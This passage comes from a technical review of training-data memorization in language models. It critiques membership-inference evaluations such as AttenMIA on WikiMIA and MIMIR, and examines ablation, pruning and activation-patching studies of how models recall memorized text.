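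The stronger claim, that few-shot memorization is an illusion, is harder to reconcile with *Don't Forget!*. Its recollected sequences had at most five exact copies and passed a filter against code and repetition, so simple templates can't explain them. Approximate copies still could explain them, because the filter didn't check for other versions of the same text. A Bible passage with four exact copies may also appear in dozens of slightly different forms, each giving the model more training on nearly the same text.

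The two papers disagree more directly about the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues associate these layers with repetitive text and code, but Eichin and colleagues excluded both and still found that memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. Their own copies also had the most strongly aligned effect there. This undermines the suggestion that earlier studies found memorization in the lower layers only because their samples contained so much code. Both sets of measurements can still be correct, since the lower layers may be important for all memorized text while attention in the last layers best distinguishes Recall sequences from the other classes.

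## Attention as a sign that a text was in the training data

A language model cannot reproduce most of the texts it trained on, but training on a text may still change how the model processes it. Membership inference tries to detect such changes to estimate whether a given text was in the model's training data. Researchers call a text that was in the training data a "member", whether or not the model can reproduce it.

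The simplest test for whether a text was in the training data measures the model's average error on the text, called the loss, and classifies texts with a low loss as training data. This works well when a model has trained on each text many times, but large language models are usually trained for only about one pass through the data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) compared models trained for different numbers of passes and found that such tests became more accurate with each additional pass.

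The usual measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2. The member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### How AttenMIA works

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, looked for membership in attention weights. They began by measuring how far each row of an attention map is from an even spread, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a row of weights over $T$ positions, with attention entropy $H_i$, it equals

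$$\text{KL}(\alpha_i \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln T - H_i$$

so it is attention entropy with the sign reversed. Members had a higher divergence than non-members in every layer of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, though the gap was small in some layers. Their attention was therefore more concentrated, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found for memorized text.

This comparison only motivated the method. The classifier itself uses two other groups of features, which Zaree and colleagues tested separately. The transitional features compare each head's attention map with the map of the head that has the same number in the next layer. Three of them measure how similar the two maps are: their correlation, the overall size of their difference, and the KL divergence between matching rows. The other two track the center of attention, the average position that a row attends to:

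$$c_i = \sum_j j\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 on positions 1 to 3 give a center of 1.42. If the head in the next layer had the same weights in reverse order, its center would be 2.58, a drift of 1.16. The classifier receives the mean and variance of this drift over all rows.

Zaree and colleagues call the similarity measures "consistency", but the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, so a high correlation doesn't mean that one mechanism continues through the layers. The similarity measures can still be useful to a classifier.

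The perturbation features measure how much a head's attention changes when the text is altered. Zaree and colleagues dropped some tokens, replaced some with unrelated ones, or put an unrelated non-member text in front, and calculated the KL divergence between the original and the new attention.

Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so the transitional features alone come to 1,840 numbers per text. Zaree and colleagues trained a small neural network on these numbers, using texts labeled as members or non-members. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four.

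### Results on WikiMIA

WikiMIA is a collection of excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. On excerpts of 32 tokens, AttenMIA's transitional version averaged an AUC of 0.990 across five models with 6.9 to 66 billion parameters. The loss test averaged 0.659, and ReCaLL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, averaged 0.901. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, AttenMIA found 87 percent of members and ReCaLL found 18 percent.

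WikiMIA's member texts are from before 2017 and its non-member texts are from 2023 or later, so a model trained between those dates cannot have seen the non-members. But this gap also lets a classifier separate the two groups by date, without detecting any effect of training.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" baselines, which use the text but not the model. One classified an excerpt as a member of the training data if it contained no dates from 2023 or later. It identified 52.3 percent of members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of non-members, compared with 43.2 percent of members for the best published membership test at the time. A classifier based on which words an excerpt contained identified 94.7 percent.

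In *SoK*, a review of membership inference, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a similar classifier on word counts. Its AUC on WikiMIA was 0.988 for 32-token excerpts, almost the same as AttenMIA's, and 0.994 for 128-token excerpts, where AttenMIA's average fell to 0.948. The most useful words for the word-count classifier included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

AttenMIA's score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence of membership. Attention weights depend on the tokens in a text, so attention to "2023" could easily reveal the date to a trained network. Zaree and colleagues report no blind baseline. They could also run the method on GPT-2. He, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia. None of the WikiMIA excerpts should therefore be members for GPT-2, apart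 from passages copied on other websites. If the AUC stayed near 0.99, the classifier would be recognizing when the text was written.

### Which version of MIMIR AttenMIA used

MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues created, avoids the problem with dates because the Pile's makers split its documents at random into training and test sets. MIMIR takes its members from the training set, which Pythia was trained on, and its non-members from the test set. In Duan and colleagues' main experiment, five membership tests did little better than guessing on this data, and none had an AUC above 0.6 for any source except code from GitHub.

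The loss test has trouble telling training texts (members) from other texts (non-members), partly because many non-members consist largely of text the model has trained on. Duan and colleagues calculated what share of a non-member's seven-word runs also occur in the training data. The average was 76.9 percent for GitHub, 72.8 percent for DM Mathematics (a set of generated math problems) and 32.5 percent for Wikipedia. When they repeated the experiment using only non-members with an overlap of at most 20 percent, the loss test's AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.678 to 0.878 on GitHub and from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers.

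The filter removed the non-members that most resembled the training data, so the remaining ones were easier to recognize even though the model and its training data had not changed. Duan and colleagues warn other researchers against altering their benchmarks in this way, but the *MIMIR* download includes both strictly and mildly filtered versions. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) states that MIMIR avoids a large difference between members and non-members because its makers shuffled the texts before splitting them. This is true of the original split, but filtering afterwards can reintroduce a difference.

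Meeus and colleagues checked each version with their word-count classifier. On the unfiltered random split, its AUC was close to 0.5 for every source. The mild filter removes non-members that share more than 80 percent of their 13-word runs with the training data. With this filter, the AUC stayed close to 0.5 except on GitHub, where it rose to 0.68. With the strict filter, it was between 0.73 and 0.86 for four of the six sources tested.

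Zaree and colleagues do not say which version they used, but their comparison figures suggest it was strictly filtered. The table's results are for Pythia-6.9B, except that Duan and colleagues used the copy trained on deduplicated data, and the word counts do not use a model. The AttenMIA column gives results for the perturbation features, which did better than the transitional ones on MIMIR.

| Source of texts | Loss test, Duan and colleagues | Loss test, Zaree and colleagues | Word counts, strict filter | AttenMIA |
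|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| arXiv papers | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Hacker News | 0.51 | 0.60 | Not tested | 0.72 |
| Web pages (Pile CC) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The loss test does far better in Zaree and colleagues' comparison than in Duan and colleagues' main experiment, as one would expect with strictly filtered data. But Zaree and colleagues may have copied their baseline figures from He and colleagues instead of running the tests again, since the two sets are almost identical. In that case, they could have tested AttenMIA on a different version of the data.

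AttenMIA's results make this unlikely. Apart from the tie at 1.00, the sources rank in the same order by AttenMIA's AUC as by how well word counts separate the strictly filtered groups. The most likely version is therefore the one that allows at most 20 percent overlap in seven-word runs. Hacker News may be an exception, since Meeus and colleagues give no figure for it under this filter.

AttenMIA still beats word counts by 0.14 to 0.21 on every source where both figures exist. Some of this gap could come from membership, and the results for Wikipedia and web pages are the best evidence for this, because word counts do only slightly better than chance there. But word counts ignore word order, which attention maps reflect, so a network trained on attention could pick up differences in content that word counts miss. The strict filter also raised the AUC of the loss test on Wikipedia from 0.516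 to 0.666 for the 12-billion-parameter model. A measure can therefore respond to a text's resemblance to the training data without detecting whether that exact text was in it.

### Training the classifier on labels

AttenMIA had another advantage over most of the methods in its comparison, because its network trains on labeled members and non-members from the same dataset it is tested on. The loss test and similar methods use a fixed formula and no labeled examples. Like Dentan and colleagues' networks, AttenMIA's network may therefore be learning differences in content. Testing on held-out texts rules out that it merely memorized individual texts, but any difference in dates or topics between members and non-members would also be present in the held-out texts.

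The need for labels also limits the method's practical use. Zaree and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the model but not to its training data, yet the attacker needs known members to train the network. They trained and tested the network on one dataset at a time, so it is unclear whether the labels must come from the same source as the texts being tested. Training it on GitHub and testing it on Wikipedia would show this. If the network has learned a general sign of membership, it should still work on the second dataset.

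They also compared single features without a trained classifier, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On GitHub texts, the distance between members and non-members was 0.704 for the best attention feature and 0.506 to 0.557 for the existing tests. This only partly avoids the problem of labels, because 0.704 is the highest value among all the heads, and the best of several hundred heads will have a high distance partly by chance. GitHub is also the source where word counts best separate members from non-members.

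When they used attention from one layer of Pythia-1.4B at a time on PubMed Central texts, every layer helped to identify members, and all 24 together worked best. They conclude that memorization is spread through the model, but if members and non-members differ in content, such as vocabulary, attention in every layer could also reflect that difference.

### Deduplication and perturbation

Deduplicating the training data barely affected AttenMIA. Zaree and colleagues compared the standard Pythia models with the deduplicated ones, using texts from GitHub and Hacker News. AttenMIA's AUC changed by at most 0.02, and the other tests' AUCs changed by at most 0.03. Zaree and colleagues conclude that deduplication is a poor defense against membership inference.

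The result also fits a classifier that recognizes content, since both sets of models were tested on the same texts. Repetition in the training data strongly promotes memorization, so a sign of memorization should have weakened after deduplication. Duan and colleagues did find that deduplication made membership tests less accurate in their main experiment, where members and non-members were more alike. Still, this is weak evidence against AttenMIA, because a text with only one copy in the Pile remained a member after deduplication, and the model's training on it hardly changed.

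The perturbation results are harder to interpret because Zaree and colleagues describe them in two incompatible ways. They first argue that changing a member (a text in the training data) turns it into a non-member, so its attention should shift more than that of a text that was never a member. When they dropped seven tokens from each WikiMIA text, attention in OPT-6.7B did shift more for members. Later, they write that attention shifts less for members than for non-members, and illustrate this with arXiv papers and Pythia-1.4B.

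Both observations could be correct, since they involve different models, texts and measures. A network can learn the direction during training, so it could be equally accurate either way. But the explanation that members become non-members predicts only the larger shift. If the direction varies between datasets, the features probably reflect something about each dataset as well as, or instead of, membership.

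### Tests on randomly split data

The experiments that control best for content suggest that a single text usually leaves only a faint trace in the model. Meeus and colleagues ran established membership tests and five newer ones on the mildly filtered version of MIMIR, excluding GitHub, and none did significantly better than chance. All the tests used the model's output, not its attention.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used a method that requires much more computation. As in the counterfactual measure of memorization, they trained many models with and without a given text, then compared the target model's loss on that text with theirs. This works even for texts that are unusually easy or hard to predict. The method detected training texts in models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC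 stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when it combines the weak evidence from multiple documents. An AUC of 0.99 from 32 tokens would therefore be extraordinary, although a model's internal state could in principle contain information that its output does not.

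In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility on better data. They trained a classifier on a model's internal state and tested it on the mildly filtered version of MIMIR, WikiMIA, and BookMIA, a similar collection of book excerpts. They report an average AUC of 0.85 on popular benchmarks. The average is weak evidence about attention in particular, because only 705 of the 2,085 features for Pythia-1B describe attention, while 650 describe the model's confidence in its predictions. Results on WikiMIA and BookMIA are also unsuitable as evidence that a classifier detects membership, since word counts alone reached AUCs of 0.99 and 0.94 on them in Meeus and colleagues' review.

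*A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* provides better data for testing this. It samples members and non-members uniformly from the training data of several open models, including Pythia, removes duplicates at several levels of strictness, and tests statistically for remaining differences between the groups. If a classifier using only attention reached a high AUC on this data, that would be much stronger evidence that training on a text has a detectable effect on attention.

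## What happens when attention is removed

A model's attention may differ between memorized text and other text without helping to produce the memorized words. Researchers can test whether it helps by ablation, which means removing some of the attention. If the model still produces a memorized suffix, that attention was not necessary for recall.

If a model stops producing a memorized suffix when attention is removed, the result is hard to interpret. Removing all attention would end recall, but it would also end every other use of context. Researchers therefore look for attention whose removal stops a model from reproducing memorized text but affects little else. Two studies report finding such attention, one by disabling attention in whole layers and the other by removing hundreds of heads at once.

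### Bypassing the attention of one layer

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) changed the attention weights in one layer at a time so that every position gives all its weight to itself. In the newsletter example, the final "get" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to "three", "Nation" and itself. After this change, the weights become 0, 0 and 1. The head still adds to the residual stream, but it brings in nothing from earlier positions.

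Menta and colleagues rejected the simpler alternative of setting the layer's attention output to zero, because later layers would then receive vectors unlike those they normally process and the model would produce gibberish. The bypass reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. For example, a head that normally puts its weight on an attention sink instead adds the value of the current token.

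They also calculated how far the bypass can change a layer's output at the last position. Leaving out a term for approximation error, the limit is

$$\|v_{\text{bypass}} - v\| \le (1 + \|W\|)\,M\,(1 - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that the position normally gives itself, $M$ is the largest distance between its vector and that of any other position, and $W$ is a linear approximation of the feed-forward layer. Bypassing a head changes nothing if each position already attends only to itself. A change in a lower layer also passes through more layers, where it can grow, so there is reason to expect more damage from bypassing early layers. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and it applies equally to memorized and other text.

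Menta and colleagues experimented on two GPT-Neo models (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). For each family, they collected 15,000 passages from the training data. The models could reproduce more than 90 percent of these passages exactly. The GPT-Neo passages had a prefix of 150 tokens and a suffix of 50, and the Pythia passages had 32 of each. The researchers also tested every altered model on five benchmarks of language and reasoning.

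| Attention bypassed | Memorized text | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Almost none reproduced | Often no better than chance |
| One layer in the last quarter | Much less reproduced | Almost unchanged |
| All layers in any one quarter | Almost none reproduced exactly | Least damage in the last quarter |

Menta and colleagues present the size of these effects in graphs. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the favorable region began at about layer 18 of 24. Memorization dropped less in larger models.

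They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization. This fits Dentan and colleagues' finding that attention maps of Recall sequences were most distinctive in the last six layers of Pythia 12B. However, bypassing attention in an early layer reduced recall more than bypassing it in a late one, and bypassing it in any quarter of the layers almost eliminated exact reproduction. Recall therefore needs attention throughout the model, and the late layers stand out only because benchmark scores held up when their attention was bypassed.

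The conclusion thus depends on how well the benchmarks measure general ability. Several are multiple-choice tests, in which a model only has to rate the correct option above a few others. With the first layer bypassed, models sometimes scored well even though they couldn't write a coherent sentence. Scores fell less on questions about science and everyday tasks than on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a long passage, and HellaSwag, where it must choose the most plausible ending to a short description. Menta and colleagues infer that many layers contribute almost exclusively to memorization, but those layers may instead help the model follow a long context, an ability the science questions hardly require.

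Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning as a Defense*, compared early and late layers in another way. They set the smallest learned weights in Pythia models to zero and tested 5,000 randomly chosen training sequences, instead of sequences already known to be memorized. These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter model, averaged over two levels of pruning (35 and 45 percent):

| Weights pruned | Sequences reproduced | Perplexity |
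|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| The same share of every layer | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| The smallest in the whole model | 1.4% | 8.20 |
| Only in the last quarter of layers | 1.0% | 8.33 |
| Only in the first quarter of layers | 1.2% | 8.79 |
| Only in attention | 0.8% | 10.79 |

Pruning the last quarter of the model removed more memorized text than pruning the first quarter and harmed prediction less. This supports Menta and colleagues, although the pruning included the feed-forward layers. In the other comparisons, pruning that reduced memorization more also raised perplexity more. Pruning attention reduced memorization most but also damaged prediction most, so the result doesn't show that attention is especially important for recall. The unpruned Pythia-410M reproduced about 1.5 percent of sequences in the comparison with light pruning but 0.5 percent in the comparison with heavier pruning,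 and this difference is unexplained.

### Removing heads with learned gates

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for attention heads that a model didn't need to predict ordinary text. They removed those heads and counted how many memorized sequences the model still reproduced.

To find the heads, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, which is either 1 or 0. A learned number $a$ controls each gate, and the head is on when $\sigma(a)$, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only the gates, for 1,000 steps, to minimize

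$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{original}}) + 0.0001 \sum \sigma(a)$$

The first term penalizes predicting worse than the intact model. The second adds a small penalty for every active head, so training switches off heads that do little to improve prediction. The selected gate setting was the one with the lowest error relative to the intact model on its batch of eight texts, out of all the settings that occurred during training.

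One set of gates was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another on LAMBADA. The table gives the WikiText results, with memorized sequences tested using a 32-token prefix. For comparison, the same number of heads were removed at random, and the results were averaged over five selections.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
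| Memorized sequences, intact | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memorized sequences, learned gates | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Memorized sequences, random removal | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| WikiText perplexity, intact | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| WikiText perplexity, learned gates | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| WikiText perplexity, random removal | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

GPT-2-XL lost 91.5 percent of its memorized sequences, while its predictions on WikiText improved. The gates trained on LAMBADA removed a different set of 558 heads and left 1,133 memorized sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is distributed over many heads. This is consistent with the finding that ablating single heads in larger Pythia models did not stop recall.

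When heads were removed at random from Pythia-2.8B, the choice of heads affected general prediction much more than exact recall. With 396 heads missing, the model could predict Wikipedia better than the intact model or far worse, depending on which heads were gone, but it lost most of its memorized sequences either way.

The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it looks because training the gates was a mild form of fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained and tested the gates on different texts, but all of them came from WikiText. GPT-2-XL had the most to gain because its original training data excluded Wikipedia. Its perplexity improved by 9 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the Pythia models, whose training data included Wikipedia.

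The memorized sequences came from the models' broader training data, which for GPT-2-XL was web pages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark used to train its gates, so the pruned GPT-2-XL may have become worse at predicting web pages in general, including those it had not memorized. Its perplexity on non-memorized web pages would show whether it had.

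The random-removal counts for GPT-2-XL also need checking. The paper reports that an average of 140, 330 and 910 sequences remained at prefix lengths of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, whether 729 or 558 heads were removed at random. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 249 random heads instead of 396 raised the 32-token count from 4,326 to 7,326. The identical GPT-2-XL averages are almost certainly a copying error, so at least one set is unreliable.

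### Attention and confidence after pruning

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro then measured how the WikiText pruning changed attention and confidence. In this table, saturation is the number of saturated rows per active head.

| Model and measure | Memorized, before | Memorized, after | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, saturation | 22,400 | 15,125 | 15,990 | 12,386 |
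| GPT-2-XL, saturation | 33,845 | 23,565 | 19,185 | 17,836 |
| Pythia-2.8B, gap between top two logits | 8.79 | 3.60 | 2.01 | 1.86 |
| GPT-2-XL, gap between top two logits | 7.68 | 3.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

Pruning reduced saturation and confidence more on memorized text than on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that pruning selectively weakens a signal that keeps the model on the memorized continuation.

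The lower confidence could be a result of failed recall rather than its cause. The logit gap is an average over the tokens the model generates, and a pruned model usually stops reciting the memorized text at some point and generates something else. Suppose the gap in Pythia-2.8B stayed at 8.79 while the model was reciting and dropped to 1.86 afterwards. The average would be about 3.60 if the model recited for a quarter of the tokens. Researchers could test this explanation by feeding the model the true suffix token by token and measuring the gap at each step.

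The saturation figures cover all heads before pruning but only the remaining heads afterwards, so the figures may differ only because pruning removed the most saturated heads. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink is saturated and may contribute little, which would make it likely to be pruned. In Pythia-2.8B, the remaining heads need not have changed at all if the removed heads averaged about 33,900 saturated rows each on memorized text, slightly more than twice the average for the remaining heads. Measuring the same heads before and after pruning would show whether they changed.

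The entropy figures look wrong. Mean attention entropy on memorized text reportedly rose from 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia-2.8B and from 1.27 to 3.53 in GPT-2-XL. If the entropies use natural logarithms, 3.65 is slightly above the maximum for a 100-token text, which occurs when every position spreads its attention evenly, and the longest prefix and suffix in the study add up to 100 tokens. The total over all heads in Pythia-2.8B hardly changed, from 2,130 to 2,290, although 39 percent of the heads were disabled. The total may still have included the disabled heads, whose attention maps the model continues to compute. Dividing 2,290 by all 1,024 heads would give a mean of 2.24, close to the original value. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro state that they counted only active heads, so the calculation needs checking before anyone concludes that attention became more diffuse.

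### Why exact recall can only fall

Both studies chose their memorized sequences because the intact models could reproduce them. The memorization scores therefore started at or near 100 percent and had almost no room to rise, so any disturbance to the model would lower them. On benchmarks, a disturbance can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed language models, mostly by storing the weights at lower precision, and compared the answers before and after. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. One 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 12.8 percent of the questions wrong that the original had answered correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. If the researchers had tested only those originally correct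 questions, accuracy would have fallen from 100 to 87.2 percent, which could easily have been mistaken for a selective loss of knowledge.

Researchers dropped the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model one after another. Accuracy changed only modestly, but more and more of the model's answers switched. Stable benchmark scores after late layers are bypassed therefore don't show that the model still processes ordinary text as it did before.

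Exact matching adds to the problem because it is strict. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) measured how soon a compressed model's output departs from the original's on ordinary text. An 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had almost the same perplexity as the original (5.505 versus 5.472) and the same average benchmark score, but its output first differed after about 36 tokens on average. If a change were equally likely at every token, only about 42 percent of 32-token continuations would stay identical. After the researchers removed about 60 percent of the weights of the 13-billion-parameter model and retrained it, the first difference came after about 8 tokens.

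By the same calculation, GPT-2-XL would drop from 5,540 sequences to 473 if pruning changed its choice of token just 7.4 percent of the time. A change of that size would not be surprising after the model lost 61 percent of its heads. The intact models' failures in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* suggest that much smaller disturbances can also break exact matches.

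Ordinary text is still not a fair comparison, because models predict memorized text with higher confidence. Dutta and colleagues found that an answer was less likely to change when the model scored it far above the second-best option. A general disturbance should therefore change fewer memorized continuations than ordinary ones.

Researchers could adapt the matched control described earlier by comparing memorized continuations with equally confident continuations of new prompts. The two sets should also match in the model's confidence in the least certain token, where a continuation is most likely to change. If removing the same heads changed memorized text more often, recall would be more fragile than confidence alone explains.

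Eichin and colleagues came close to this when they zeroed a tiny share of Pythia's parameters. Their appendix describes measuring how many generated tokens changed on control text, but their figures show only the average error on that text. They also did not match the controls for confidence. They chose the parameters for their influence on the same 64 memorized sequences they tested, so the parameters might matter much less for other memorized text.

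Chen and colleagues added the same kind of random noise to the output of a model's first layer while it processed memorized and unmemorized text. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 50 percent of the typical size of the layer's output values. They then compared the later layers with those from a run without noise. The later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but they corrected less of it for memorized sequences. This is better evidence that recall is fragile, because the measure doesn't require an exact match. The two groups still differed in the model's confidence and probably in text type, and the unmemorized group contained only sequences on which the model got every token wrong. Chen and colleagues infer that memorization relies on specific components, but adding noise that spreads through the whole model doesn't isolate any component.

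The ablation studies establish that a model can lose most of its exact recall and keep its scores on some tests of general ability. They do not show where the model stores the text, or whether removing attention disrupts recall more than it would disrupt any other long, exact continuation. Huang and colleagues froze the learned weights of the attention heads in a small Pythia model and trained the remaining weights on new passages. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized about 40 tokens of it on average, roughly 80 percent as many as a model with all its weights trainable. Attention learned from other text was enough to retrieve the new passages. Removing attention can therefore stop a model from recalling a passage even if the attention heads never stored it.

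## How a memorized continuation starts and keeps going

If a model can recall a passage using attention heads that never stored it, recall must involve several components with different functions. Some researchers have studied how a single memorized word emerges across layers. Others have studied a whole suffix to find out which tokens depend on the prefix and what keeps the model reciting once it has begun.

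### One word from layer to layer

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studied how models predict the last word of English idioms. A model that continues "crying over spilt" with "milk" has almost certainly learned the phrase, because "wine" or "water" would fit the grammar and meaning equally well. The researchers removed idioms with fewer than four words, such as "break a leg", and idioms whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase. Of the remaining 814, the medium-sized GPT-2 completed 364 correctly.

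Haviv and colleagues converted the vector at the last position into next-token probabilities after every layer and tracked the word the model eventually chose. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, this word began at an average rank of about 3,000 for the memorized idioms. It climbed almost to the top over the first 20 layers, while its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply and ended above 0.6. These two phases were much less distinct for idioms the model got wrong and for snippets of Wikipedia, where the probability ended at about 0.2.

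Haviv and colleagues also switched off most of the output of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Medium, in up to three neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in early layers often changed the memorized word, but the effect fell quickly over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, it lowered the model's confidence but rarely changed the word. They conclude that the model retrieves memorized information in its early layers. However, they ran this test only on memorized idioms, so the early layers may be just as important for ordinary text. Disabling the first layer changed every answer, which is expected because that layer helps encode each token.

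More recent work suggests that the late rise in probability also occurs without recall. When Chen and colleagues applied the same layer-by-layer reading to whole passages in several model families, probabilities rose slowly and then jumped in the later layers for both memorized and unmemorized text. Memorized tokens reached much higher probabilities than unmemorized ones, often by more than 0.5, and were predictable well before the last layer. They suggest that the early layers gather what the model needs for exact recall and the later layers turn it into output.

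### Trigger tokens in the prefix

An idiom requires one recalled word, whereas a memorized passage requires dozens in a row. Huang and colleagues investigated whether the prefix determines all of them. They collected 100 texts of 256 tokens, published after the Pile was compiled, and checked that none shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it. They then inserted these texts into the continued training of Pythia models and used activation patching to trace each recited token back to the prefix:

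1. They ran the model on a memorized prefix and the part of the suffix it had already produced, and recorded the next token.
2. They ran it on a random text from the Pile and saved the vector at every position and layer.
3. They repeated the first run, but replaced the vector of one prefix token at one layer with the saved vector from the same place.
4. They checked whether the model still predicted the memorized token.

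If the prediction changes, the token depends on the information at that place. The dependence of the suffix token at step *t* on the prefix is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of replacements at location *l* after which the model still produces the token. If the most damaging location leaves the token intact in 30 percent of attempts, the score is 0.7. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but only the minimum agrees with its statement that the first suffix token always scores 1.)

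The score fell as the recitation went on, and many suffix tokens did not depend on the prefix at all. Some depended on nearby structure instead. For example, an object depended on its verb, and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model fills in part of the suffix as it would in any text.

Replacing a token's vector in the middle layers, where it encodes more than the token's identity, often still had an effect. This suggests that the trigger depends partly on meaning, and rewording the opening of the first Harry Potter book supported the idea. Pythia-6.9B still reached "perfectly normal, thank you very much" when the prefix began with "The Dursley family" or moved the couple to Oak Street. But with "glad" in place of "proud", the model wrote that the Dursleys were delighted to have a young man staying with them. No single word determined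 whether the model recited the passage, since replacing "Dursley" with "Weasley" stopped the recitation in one wording but not in another.

A low dependence score doesn't prove that the model produced the token through ordinary language modeling. Huang and colleagues replaced one location at a time, so if two prefix tokens carried the same information, the model could still use one when the other was replaced. The part of the suffix already recited also remained in the text and could act as a new prompt. Chen and colleagues found that Pythia models often needed no more than half of a 32-token prefix to produce the whole memorized suffix. Twenty tokens into a recitation, a model may therefore be recalling the passage from what it has just written.

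Replacing the prefix and the recited tokens, first separately and then together, would help distinguish these cases. If the model still predicted the next token from a few neighboring words, general language ability would be a better explanation.

### What ordinary language modeling contributes

Comparing the paired models gives a more direct estimate. The control model, which never trained on the inserted passages, correctly predicted about 25 percent of the tokens that the other model memorized. Ordinary language modeling is enough to predict these tokens, at least when the preceding text is correct.

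For the remaining 75 percent, Huang and colleagues patched values from the model that had memorized a passage into the control model. Replacing the vectors at the last layer made the control model produce the next memorized token 85 percent of the time. But with a replacement at any single layer, the success rate fell close to zero by four tokens. The prefix evidently doesn't contain one compact representation of the passage that a model can decode.

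They also tested whether the control model's own components could do the work if they received the right input. For a feed-forward layer, they compared three success rates:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

In all three cases, the control model received the other values it needed from the memorizing model. For $p_{\text{none}}$, the control model's feed-forward layer used its own input. For $p_{\text{in}}$, it received the memorizing model's input, and for $p_{\text{out}}$, the memorizing model's output replaced the layer's output. If the rates were 10, 40 and 60 percent, *R* would be 0.6, meaning the control model's weights could supply 60 percent of the layer's contribution.

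*R* was above 0.5 for most feed-forward layers and, in the equivalent test, for most attention layers. It was only about 0.3 for feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which suggests that training on the passages changed these components most. The low values are more informative than the high ones because the two models' training barely differed, so most of their components should be similar anyway.

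If ordinary language ability helps a model to memorize, text that resembles language should be easier to memorize than nonsense. Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each inserted passage and found that models usually memorized less of the shuffled version. Models also memorized longer stretches when the researchers inserted the passages later in training, after the models had become better at predicting text in general. So a distinctive string of rare tokens is not enough to make a passage easy to memorize, although Lasy and colleagues, among others, cite the rare-token head as evidence that such tokens matter for recall.

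### Starting and continuing

A model that can no longer start reciting a memorized passage may still be able to continue it. Huang and colleagues applied three published methods for removing memorized text to GPT-Neo 125M. After one of them, the model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from its third line and drifted into a saying about travel. When the prompt included two more lines and the words "Feed'st thy light's", it completed the passage exactly.

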